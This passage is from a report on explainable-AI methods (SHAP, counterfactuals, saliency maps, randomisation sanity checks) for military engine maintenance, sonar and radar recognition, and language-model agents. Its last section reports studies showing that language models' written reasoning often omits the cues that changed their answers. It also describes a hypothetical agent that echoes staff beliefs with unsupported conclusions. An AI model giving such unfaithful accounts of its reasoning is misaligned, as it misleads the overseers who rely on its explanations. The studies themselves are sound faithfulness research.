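| Every combination, equally often | 0.50 | 0.00 |

All the arithmetic is correct. Being male adds 0.10 when the baseline is the whole pool of applicants, whose average score is 0.90. It adds 0.50 when the baseline has equal numbers of men and women, because the average is then 0.50. The matching method splits the credit because anyone who knows that an applicant lifts well can infer that he is a man and therefore scores 1. Lundberg and Lee's original definition of SHAP uses matching records, and an inspector who relied on it here would conclude that the model weighs strength and sex equally.

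Filling gaps from all records avoids that mistake but can produce rows that no real engine would generate, such as full thrust with hardly any fuel flow, and the model's scores for those rows may be meaningless. Merrick and Taly recommend reading every attribution as a comparison with a stated reference group. The mechanic may find that "hours" matters a great deal when an engine is compared with the whole fleet, but not at all when it is compared with engines of the same age.

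### The cost of exact values

Since each feature can be present or absent, $M$ features form $2^M$ groups. Thirty features form more than a billion groups, and each group needs its own average over baseline engines. Software therefore has to estimate the values or use some property of the model to shorten the calculation.

KernelSHAP estimates them, and works with any model. It resembles LIME in that it samples groups of features, queries the model with the rest filled in, and fits a weighted sum. The difference lies in the weight, which for a group $S$ is

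$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

This formula gives the most weight to very small and very large groups because they show most directly what a feature does almost on its own, or what happens when it is almost the only one missing. The regression gives the exact Shapley values when run on every group, but only estimates, which can change from one run to the next, when run on a sample. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that KernelSHAP by default fills gaps from a fixed reference set, so it also assumes that the features are independent of one another. This assumption rarely holds for engine sensors.

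Sensor histories require even more computation because every reading at every moment can count as a feature. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) examined models that predict the remaining life of jet engines. Running KernelSHAP on every combination of sensor and time step would have taken too much computation, so the paper used less demanding methods.

Many models for tabular data are large collections of decision trees, and any one path through a tree tests only a few features. TreeSHAP can therefore handle together all the groups of features that lead to the same endpoint, without running the model separately for each. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) showed that this yields exact values, meaning values free of sampling error, in a time that grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the size of the problem. For one kidney-disease data set, the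 paper estimated that general-purpose methods would have needed almost two days of processor time. The user still has to decide how to represent an absent feature, and TreeSHAP's default differs from KernelSHAP's.

### Two engines' worth of repairs from one explanation

Return to the invented engine, and suppose that its model uses only two features, vibration and hours. Both are high. Two different models could give it the same score of 0.90:

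| Engine's condition | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither high (baseline) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| High vibration only | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| High hours only | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Both high | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With two features there are only two joining orders, so the Shapley value is the average of two differences. For vibration,

$$\phi^A_{\text{vib}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30-0.10)+(0.90-0.20)\big] = 0.45, \qquad \phi^B_{\text{vib}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.55-0.10)+(0.90-0.45)\big] = 0.45$$

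and for hours,

$$\phi^A_{\text{hrs}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.20-0.10)+(0.90-0.30)\big] = 0.35, \qquad \phi^B_{\text{hrs}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.45-0.10)+(0.90-0.55)\big] = 0.35$$

The mechanic sees the same bar chart under both models, with 0.45 for vibration and 0.35 for hours. Suppose she repairs the vibration fault. The engine still has high hours, and its risk falls to 0.20 under model A but only to 0.45 under model B. If the squadron flies engines with a risk below 0.25, the repaired engine can fly under model A but stays grounded under model B. In that case, a planner might send it straight for overhaul rather than pay for two jobs.

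The models differ in how the features combine. In B, each feature adds a fixed amount regardless of the other. In A, 0.50 of the 0.80 rise occurs only when both are present. SHAP divides that 0.50 equally between the two features, so its values don't show the joint effect, which the mechanic needs to know about.

An expert could recover it. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues propose SHAP interaction values, which report joint effects separately and would show a joint effect of 0.50 for A and none for B. For models other than trees, though, these values take far more computation. On the kidney data, the estimated processor time for general-purpose methods rose from two days to more than three years. Changing the baseline also works here. If the comparison is with an engine that has the same high hours but normal vibration, vibration contributes 0.70 in A and 0.45 in B, which is what the repair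 would achieve in each.

Whether LIME reveals the difference depends on $\sigma$. Suppose the program tries all four conditions equally often and measures distance by the number of features changed. With a very large $\sigma$, LIME gives 0.45 and 0.35 for both models, as SHAP does. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the figures for model A rise towards 0.70 and 0.60, while those for model B stay the same. The larger figures are closer to the effects of single repairs, but 0.70 and 0.60 add up to 1.30, well above the 0.80 they are supposed to explain.

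*Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (2026) found that SHAP tools return probabilities for some models and log-odds for others, so the raw values cannot be compared across models. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of failure to the chance of no failure. On the log-odds scale, the engine's attributions are 2.47 and 1.93 in A and 2.40 and 2.00 in B. They are no longer identical, but no mechanic would choose a different repair because of the difference.

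### Counterfactual explanations

What the mechanic was really asking is what would have to change for the engine to pass. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, usually the nearest one, that would have produced a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed finding it by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x'), \qquad d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

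Here $x$ is the original engine, $x'$ the altered engine, and $y'$ the target score. The squared term penalises an altered engine whose score misses the target, and the program increases $\lambda$ until the miss is small enough. The distance $d$ adds up the absolute changes, each divided by that feature's typical spread in the data (MAD, the median absolute deviation). Adding up absolute changes favours answers that alter only a few features, which are easier to read.

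With the squadron's limit of 0.25, the two models give different counterfactuals. Under A, normal vibration would be enough to clear the engine, while under B the hours would have to be normal too. With a limit of 0.50 the difference could disappear again, because normal vibration alone would clear the engine under both models. A counterfactual shows the mechanic only which side of the limit the engine would fall on, so the software should print the new score beside it.

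Some counterfactuals are useless in practice. Nobody can take flying hours off an engine, so a counterfactual with fewer hours effectively means an overhaul or a different engine. The 2017 paper advises considering which features a person can change and offering several counterfactuals instead of one. It also warns that the altered record must be one that could exist. A counterfactual that changes a feature proves that the score depends on it, but the model may also use features that the counterfactual leaves unchanged.

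Attributions and counterfactuals share another difficulty. The definition requires that "all other variables had remained constant", and the paper assumes no knowledge of cause and effect. A real repair seldom changes only one input. Replacing a worn bearing may lower both vibration and oil temperature, so the score could fall further than predicted. Tightening a loose sensor mount may return the reading to normal without fixing the crack in the shaft. *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* describes a model of heart-attack risk that relied partly on whether a patient had had a fall-risk assessment, possibly as a sign of age and frailty. Cancelling the assessments would improve the scores without preventing any heart attacks. Likewise, 0.20 and 0.45 are what the models would predict after the repair, and the engine may behave differently.

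### Finding faults in data and models

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues provide the best documented case of researchers using these methods to find faults in tabular data. They had records of 147,000 hospital procedures, with 2,185 features each, and a model that predicted how long a procedure would take. They trained the model on one year of data, then simulated the hospital using it over the next three years. They used TreeSHAP to divide the model's error, rather than its predictions, among the features, so they could see which features increased the error.

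Two-thirds of the way through the data, the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the share of the error attributed to room 6 jumped at that point. The same charts also showed a spike in the error from the general anaesthesia feature, which the researchers traced to a real, temporary configuration problem in the hospital's records system. A feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, had gone from reducing the model's error to increasing it, because new technology and staffing had changed how long treatment for the condition took.

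Crossed wires between two vibration sensors could leave similar traces in an air force's data. But the technique needs the true outcome of each case, which an air force never learns if it replaces a suspect engine early.

Attributions are also good at exposing leakage, which occurs when a feature gives away the answer in a way it won't in real use. *AquaSense-ICS* (Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati, 2026) reports that a common way of testing gave a score of 0.9998 out of 1 on water-quality data. The labels had been computed from the input features, so the model only had to work out the labelling rule. *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease* (Shetty, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports suspiciously high SHAP values for a free-text examination field in the records of 1,121 children. The field contained phrases such as "wheeze present",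 and wheeze was one of the diagnoses the model had to predict.

A leak can raise the test score so little that the score alone would not reveal it. The disease-onset study found that blood-pressure drugs were among the strongest predictors of high blood pressure, which suggested that some patients already had the condition but no diagnosis code for it. Removing those patients and retraining lowered the model's score only from 0.924 to 0.922, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

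Reliance on irrelevant features can do more damage. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94.0% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". Of the training posts that contained that word, 99% were about atheism. On fresh web pages the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, barely better than chance. A version trained after people had removed many such words did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). When the researchers showed both classifiers' explanations to people with no expertise in machine learning, most picked the one that did better on the web pages.

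When an explanation exposed one of these faults, it only had to give a person a lead to check against the data. A list with no suspicious features proves much less, since a leak can come through a feature that looks legitimate. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) also identify limits on what SHAP and counterfactuals can reveal about any sufficiently complex model.

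### What Fiddler and Virtualitics document

Both companies publish technical documentation for their commercial products. For tabular models, Fiddler offers SHAP and its own variant, Fiddler SHAP, both of which use KernelSHAP. TreeSHAP is available but switched off by default. In *ExplainMethod*, Fiddler recommends Fiddler SHAP for most uses. This variant builds on Merrick and Taly's work and compares the record with a distribution of baselines, so it can give a confidence interval for each feature's contribution.

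Fiddler's simpler options include replacing each feature with its average or with zero. Zero is a risky baseline for machinery, since an engine with zero hours is new, while one with zero oil pressure is about to seize. According to Fiddler's guide, a feature with no effect on the prediction receives zero credit, and features that carry the same information share the credit. These two properties conflict in the moving-company example, where lifting ability has no effect on the score but carries information about sex.

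Virtualitics' *explainer* reference lists both SHAP and LIME. The module's written explanations rank features by SHAP unless the developer chooses LIME, and cover only three features by default. According to Virtualitics' *Leverage Explainable AI Using the XAI Dashboard Element*, the module works only on tabular data; the sample code uses SHAP to explain a tree-based model. The documentation does not specify which SHAP algorithm the module uses. The commentator raechipera, in *Your "Explainable AI" Requirement Isn't Doing What You Think*, complains that vendors' proposals to government typically omit this detail. The commentator's group builds interpretable systems and so has an interest in the complaint, but the complaint is fair because changing the algorithm can change the baseline.

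Both products have a function that suits the mechanic better than their bar charts. Fiddler lets users edit an input and see the new prediction immediately, and Virtualitics has a scenario-planning tool for the same purpose. The mechanic could type in a normal vibration reading and see a prediction of 0.20 or 0.45.

The public doesn't know whether military mechanics have these tools. Virtualitics promises "explainability" in its announcement about the Minuteman III and the bomber fleet but names no method, so the people who maintain the missiles may see SHAP values, LIME coefficients or something else.

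## Explaining image and sonar recognition with saliency maps

A mechanic can ask how much vibration added to a risk score because vibration has its own column in the table. In a photograph or sonar image, the inputs are thousands of pixels, and the brightness of one pixel means little by itself. Explanation software for images therefore displays feature attributions as a saliency map, which is a heat map laid over the picture. Warm colours usually mark the areas that mattered most to the output.

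Suppose a navy's classifier, which recognises ships in photographs from a low-flying drone, gives one photograph a score of 0.92 for "ship". A tester covers one part of the photograph at a time with a grey patch and runs the classifier again each time.

| Part covered | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Hull | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Wake | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Sea | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Sky | 0.91 | 0.01 |

On the resulting saliency map, the wake is red and the hull is almost as pale as the water. This could not be inferred from the score of 0.92. The classifier seems to depend on the wake, and it still reports a ship with a score of 0.85 when the hull is hidden.

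### Masking methods

The tester's procedure is called occlusion. When the hull's location is unknown, software slides a square patch across the whole image and gives each pixel the average drop in score over all the patch positions that covered it. If the patch is smaller than the object, the part still showing may be enough to keep the score high.

*RISE* (2018), a paper that DARPA's explainable AI programme partly funded, introduced a method of the same name that covers many places at once. The program draws a coarse grid, keeps each cell with a fixed probability and blanks the rest. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which softens the edges, and shifts it slightly at random. After running the model on the image under many such masks, it computes for each pixel $i$

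$$a_i = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M_i]}\;\mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M)\cdot M_i\big]$$

Here $x$ is the image, $M$ is a random mask with values from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible), $M_i$ is its value at pixel $i$, and $f$ is the model's score. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that if the mask contains only zeros and ones, $a_i$ is the average score when pixel $i$ is visible.

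A RISE value is therefore different from a drop in score. Suppose the four parts of the ship picture act independently, so that covering all of them leaves a score of 0.20, and each mask keeps each part half the time. The RISE values are then 0.870 for the wake, 0.595 for the hull, 0.570 for the sea and 0.565 for the sky. The sky's value is above 0.5 because the wake is often visible when the sky is. Only the differences between pixels are informative, and display software commonly stretches the colours to show them, which can make a map with tiny differences look as decisive as this one.

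Neither method suits an object detector, which draws boxes around several objects and labels each box. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) adapted RISE for detectors as D-RISE. It weights each mask by how well a detection in the masked image matches the original one in position and category. Each box gets its own map, including boxes drawn by mistake. *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) describes a scan of a single nodule in which a detector marked two. D-RISE could explain the false box separately, while the other methods in the comparison explained both boxes together.

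### Methods that need the model's internals

A gradient map measures only how much the score would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. Computing this derivative, $\partial S/\partial x_i$ for score $S$ and pixel $i$, takes one backward pass through the network. The map is often speckled, and it can miss important areas. When a score is already close to its maximum, a tiny change to any pixel of the wake may not affect it, even though removing the whole wake would change it a great deal. Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplying by the difference between the two.

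Grad-CAM works at a deeper level. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, $A^1, A^2, \dots$, each of which responds to some pattern in the picture. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight and adds them up:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

$Z$ is the number of cells in a grid, so $\alpha_k$ is the average effect of grid $k$ on the score. Enlarging the result to fit the image gives a smooth blob. The averaging discards information about location, which causes problems when a picture contains several objects. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, cite a scene with five airplanes in which Grad-CAM marked only one.

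| Method | Access to the model | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Parameters and internal calculations | One run and one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | Values and gradients in one internal layer | One run and one backward pass |
| Occlusion | Inputs and outputs only | One run for each patch position |
| RISE | Inputs and outputs only | Often hundreds or thousands of runs |
| D-RISE | Images in, boxes and scores out | Often hundreds or thousands of runs |

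A navy can use masking on a sealed product without the contractor's help, but for a gradient map, the contractor has to hand over the network or make the map itself.

### What the ship map leaves open

The saliency map shows where the evidence is, but not what it is. The red patch would look the same whether the classifier was responding to the brightness of the wake, the texture of the foam or the V shape. To find out, the tester has to change one property while keeping the others the same.

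In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much each part of a radar image contributed to a network's classification. They used MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, and divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding clutter. Three parts have only eight possible combinations, so they could test them all to compute each part's Shapley value, a measure of its contribution. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total contribution. The network with the largest clutter share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%.

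Li and colleagues suspected that the networks were using the brightness of the clutter, because the contrast between vehicle and ground varied by vehicle type in the same way in the training and test images. When they evened out this contrast but left the ground's texture unchanged, the clutter's share of the decision fell, but networks with many parameters still relied on it. Brightness therefore explained part of the reliance on clutter and texture apparently explained another part, which no heat map of the original images could have established.

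The score of 0.30 suggests that the ship classifier would miss a stationary ship, but that score came from a picture with a grey patch in it, and an anchored ship has ordinary water behind it. The hull may also matter more when there is no wake, since the tester measured the hull's drop of 0.07 with the wake in view. Testing the classifier on photographs of anchored ships would settle whether it misses them. Photographs of empty wakes and of small, fast boats would show whether it also raises false alarms.

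The grey patch is a problem because a model can behave erratically on pictures unlike any it has seen. When Klotz and colleagues blacked out part of a field in an aerial image, the score for "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. With most of the image black, it was still 0.38. Dark areas in radar and sonar images can be shadows. A black rectangle over a piece of seabed could look like the acoustic shadow of a mine, so it might add evidence instead of removing it. Li and colleagues filled hidden areas with faint noise, partly because radar shadows are dark.

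Experiments on MSTAR show how hard such results are to interpret. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) recounts one in which removing the clutter from the test images cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%. The classifier may have relied on the clutter, or it may have failed because the blank surroundings were unlike its training images. Shaya avoided this ambiguity by training new networks on masked images. A network trained only on the vehicle got 98.5% right, and one trained only on a thin frame of ground around the edge got 73.3%, where guessing would give 10%. These figures measure how much information each region holds, not how much a network trained on whole images relies on each.

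### Radar networks in unfamiliar places

Shaya's main experiments used a newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain. With the vehicle removed, accuracy was still 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. Shaya then trained networks on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on factory, urban and woodland scenes.

| What the network saw | Accuracy on training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
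|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

On new ground, the network trained on whole images did worse than the one trained without backgrounds, because it had relied on the background. A large model pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better. When the vehicle was removed from the images, it was 4 to 6 points more accurate than the ordinary network, though the two scored about the same on whole images.

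An earlier study that Shaya cites had already found signs of this kind of fault by applying Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6% accuracy on MSTAR. The saliency maps indicated that the network relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types, and the masking experiments support that finding. But the maps could not have predicted how far accuracy would fall in a new place. The background was also only part of the problem, since even the vehicle-only network lost 64 points. Similarly, if a map for the ship classifier highlights the wake in red, that is a good reason to collect pictures of anchored ships, but the classifier still has to be run on them to measure its accuracy.

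### Kitware's toolkit in the Pentagon's test programme

Kitware's XAITK-Saliency library makes saliency maps by masking parts of an image (Hu, Tunison and colleagues, *Xaitk-Saliency*, 2023). One component makes altered copies of the image, using a sliding window or random masks. The tester's own model scores the copies, and another component combines the masks and scores into a map for each class or detected object. The 2023 version offered occlusion and RISE for classifiers and D-RISE for detectors. It left out Grad-CAM because the library was meant to work without access to a model's internals.

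The library is intended mainly for data scientists, researchers and machine-learning practitioners. The XAITK project page also mentions developers who want to build the maps into a product. Hu and colleagues motivate the library with a hypothetical case similar to the ship example. Two models detect aircraft equally well in overhead images, but one has learned to rely on the aircraft's shadows. A saliency map might show which model will fail when there are no shadows.

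Hu and colleagues published a comparison of two detectors, which scored 30.8 and 25.9 out of 100 on VisDrone, a set of about 10,000 drone images. For pedestrians, the better detector's saliency maps highlighted heads and feet, while the other's highlighted torsos. Hu and colleagues did not test whether this difference affected performance on new kinds of images, and they leave open whether a map's quality predicts how well a model generalises. The comparison shows that detectors with similar outputs can have different maps, but it does not show which map a buyer should prefer.

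Another use is in surveillance systems that track a person from one camera to the next. The researchers trained a small classifier to tell two similar-looking people apart, then used occlusion to find the areas that distinguished them, such as shoes or a missing shirt logo. This is a modest and sensible use, since a person can check at once whether the shoes differ. User studies would be needed to show whether the maps lead to better decisions.

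Kitware's *Understanding AI with Saliency Maps* (2022) is fairly careful in its claims. It acknowledges that the maps do not explain a model completely, and says they may reveal poor training, deliberate tampering with training data or reliance on irrelevant features. It also links the maps to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, arguing that they help establish when a system can be trusted. The pedestrian maps give little support to this larger claim.

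JATIC exists because Pentagon programmes were each building their own test tools, with no guarantee that the tools would work together. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024), the company received a one-year award of $2.2 million to continue work on XAITK and the Natural Robustness Toolkit, which alters images as a real sensor might, for instance by blurring them. Kitware planned to combine the two so that saliency maps would help explain why a model fails on degraded images.

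A worked example in the documentation for the companion, NRTK, applies the idea to 25 VisDrone images. The program blurs the images or covers up to half their pixels with white specks, runs a detector, and makes D-RISE maps from 150 masks. In the image Kitware discusses, blur hardly affected detection of a large object in the foreground. A few specks cut the detector's confidence sharply, and the map shifted towards nearby pedestrians. With more specks, the map returned to the original object and looked right again, but at the next noise level the detector found nothing.

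Kitware's written observations cover one picture, and readers have no maps to check them against because the published run of the example stopped on a software conflict before drawing any. The code also appears to fill masked areas with the wrong shade. It multiplies the images' average colour by 255, although the values already seem to be on a scale from 0 to 255, and the overflow turns a dark grey into a light one. The fill colour can change the map, so a tester who copies the code should correct this line.

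### The randomisation tests and the replies to them

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain and UC Berkeley tested whether popular saliency maps depended on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back, and redrew the map at each stage. A network of random numbers has learned nothing, so its map should look different from the trained network's. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

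Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even when every parameter was random. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of plain gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network and produces crisp, attractive pictures. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

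With Integrated Gradients, the map's positive and negative values lost almost all relation to the original ones as soon as the top layers were randomised, but a bird in the picture remained recognisable. The bird was still visible because the method multiplies gradients by the image itself. In a saliency map of a sonar image, the outline of an object and its shadow might remain visible for the same reason, and an officer could take this as a sign that the network had recognised a mine.

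Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had influenced the result. If an image contains a single centred object, even a random network may respond mostly to that object, and its map will rightly match the trained network's. They built tasks that ruled this out. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the correct half for the trained network and both halves for the random one. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a map must depend on the model, but conclude that passing the test may not be enough to separate good methods from bad.

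In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticised how the 2018 test was scored. The test rewards maps that change when the model is randomised, and they proved that a map of pure noise gets a nearly ideal result under SSIM, a common measure of image similarity, because noise never resembles the original. They also showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the lower-layer activity intact, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the 2018 test, beat plain gradients when they blurred parts of the image and checked whether the model's score fell as the map implied.

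These objections weaken the tests as a way of ranking methods, but nobody disputes the warning that an attractive map can reveal little about the model. Researchers still use the tests but have changed the measurements. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises the parameters in the same way but deliberately leaves out SSIM. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

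Cosine similarity, which compares two lists of numbers by their direction, can be a misleading test of RISE. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical images, found that RISE maps before and after randomisation were almost identical by this measure, even though the ranking of image patches changed. The ship example shows how this can happen. Its four RISE values have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with a completely flat map because they all contain the same large average score. A tester who used only cosine similarity might wrongly conclude that RISE maps do not depend on the model.

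### Tests on sonar and aerial images

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended the randomisation tests to sonar in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They trained one detector on correctly labelled sonar images of marine debris and another on random labels and distorted boxes. None of the explanation methods they tried failed, though for some objects the maps differed only in strength and texture. When they randomised the parameters of three detectors for ordinary photographs, the results depended more on the detector than on the explanation method. Faster R-CNN, an older detector, produced checkerboard patterns that persisted after randomisation. The test on photographs used only 15 images, and the results were judged partly by eye. Still, it suggests that a navy should repeat the test whenever it changes the detector rather than rely on a method's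 general reputation.

For aerial and satellite images, Klotz and colleagues compared five explanation methods on three collections of land-cover images, with random maps as a control. One measure tests whether removing the areas a map rates highest lowers the model's score the most. Occlusion did best, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.40 for random maps. On a similar measure that removes whole segments, the best methods averaged 0.61 and random maps 0.47. The maps therefore contained real information, but on the second measure they were not much better than random. Farmland and forest fill much of an image, so removing a few pixels changes little. The gap might be wider for a small target such as a ship.

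Such measures have the same problem as the grey patch, because they also work by covering pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, notes that results depend on the size of the covered areas, what fills them and which class's score the tester records. Klotz and colleagues found that filling with the average colour and removing the least important areas first gave the most consistent results. They also cite a review of about 200 remote-sensing papers in which only 16 measured the quality of their explanations. Most of the others relied on people looking at the maps.

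Another common check is whether the map falls on the target. This is easy to measure but can favor unfaithful maps. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that a map can fall on the object without reflecting what the model uses, and that a map beside the object can be faithful if the model uses the surroundings. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) recommends its new radar maps partly because they preserve more detail of the target, but that detail is no advantage if the network relies on the ground around the vehicle.

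## Explanations written by language models

A heat map marks an area, but the officer has to work out what it means. A language model, a program that generates text, can put a reason into plain sentences. Companies now offer armed forces language-model agents that can also search databases, run other software, draft assessments and recommend courses of action. "Explainable" can refer to several kinds of record that these products supply, and each kind is evidence of something different.

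Suppose a brigade's staff ask an agent about an enemy air-defence battery. They write that in their view the battery has moved north to protect a bridge, and they ask for an assessment. The agent searches the brigade's files and replies that the battery has moved north and will be able to cover the bridge within 48 hours. It cites three reports:

- Satellite images from Monday show four of the battery's six launchers missing from their usual positions.
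- Observers counted eleven fuel trucks driving north on Monday night.
- The battery's radar has not transmitted since Sunday.

Every citation is accurate, but the conclusion does not follow from the reports. The launchers may be in a repair shed, the trucks may belong to another unit, and a battery can switch off its radar without moving. No report mentions the bridge or gives any reason to expect something within 48 hours. An officer tracing the conclusion's source might have five things to look at.

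| Record | Where it comes from | What it is evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons after the answer | The model writes them on request | Grounds that would fit the answer | Whether those grounds produced it |
| Reasoning before the answer | The model writes it as it works | Text the model could use when it answered | Whether the answer depended on it |
| Citations | The model or a search tool links a statement to a document | Where to check the statement | Whether the document shaped the conclusion or supports it |
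| Training-data attribution | Software ranks training examples | Where a habit may have come from | Whether the answer would differ without them |
| Agent log | Software records each search and action | What the agent retrieved and did | Why |

### Reasons written after the answer

A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens. It computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, picks one, and repeats. If $x$ is the question together with the reports, $y$ is the answer and $r$ is the set of reasons the officer asks for afterwards, then

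$$y \sim p(y \mid x), \qquad r \sim p(r \mid x, y)$$

where $\sim$ means "drawn from". The reasons come after the answer, so they cannot have contributed to it. The model would write reasons in the same way for an answer that somebody else had typed in. If the officer changed "moved north" to "stayed at its base", the model could probably defend that from the same reports, with the launchers under repair and the radar off to avoid detection.

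*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model's stated reasons are unlikely to be genuine introspection, because the model generates them by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about how that process went. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts that such text can suggest a hypothesis or communicate a possible reason, but argues that it does not identify the source of a decision.

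These arguments are based on how the models work, but measurements give a less bleak picture. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers had some models predict how another model would behave, with and without that model's explanations of itself. The explanations raised the share of correct predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But explanations could also be badly misleading. In a dilemma about pedestrians, one model's explanation implied that it would not swerve, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

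An officer can also ask the agent for a counterfactual, a change to the reports that would alter its decision, then make that change and run the agent again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested models this way and found that larger models more often proposed edits that did change their decisions. A prompt that guided the models with rationales led to smaller edits, closer to the evidence people would pick. These edits looked more sensible but were less faithful, which only the second run could reveal.

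### Reasoning text written before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. The order of events is now

$$c \sim p(c \mid x), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, c)$$

where $c$ is the reasoning text. Since the answer comes after $c$, the text can do real work, for instance by storing the intermediate results of a long calculation. But the answer still depends on $x$ as well. The staff's remark that the battery had moved north is part of $x$, and it can affect the answer without appearing anywhere in $c$.

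Engineers often overlook the limits of these explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, the figure was 17 of 27, which is a small sample but an uncomfortable result for military buyers.

According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models' written reasoning in 2023 by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared reasoning texts from the same model on the same question. Pairs that reached opposite answers were 96% as similar as pairs that agreed, though one model, GPT-4o, did change its reasoning when it changed its answer. An officer who read such a text without its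 conclusion might not be able to tell what the answer would be.

Asking a language model for reasons can also change its decision. In an experiment on affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking for a rationale before the answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of the main choices. An army that tests an agent without written reasoning and then turns that reasoning on for users is, in effect, fielding an untested system.

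### When a cue changes the answer

In the main experiments on faithfulness, researchers add a cue to a question and check whether the model mentions it in its reasoning. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, using models that had no special training in long reasoning. For example, they put a supposed expert's opinion in the prompt, or arranged the worked examples so that the positions of the answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards the cue, but their explanations didn't mention it.

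In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models trained to reason at length mention the cues that change their answers, using six kinds of cue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such cues 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The written reasoning was longer when it left the cue out, so readers cannot take length as a sign of candour.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a cue and then with each of six cues pointing to a wrong answer. Whenever a model switched to the cued answer, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the cue. A second method searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models. The results below leave out the sixth cue, a change in the order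 of the options, which rarely made models switch to the cued answer.

| Cue | Switched answers | Cue acknowledged, by the single judge | Cue acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
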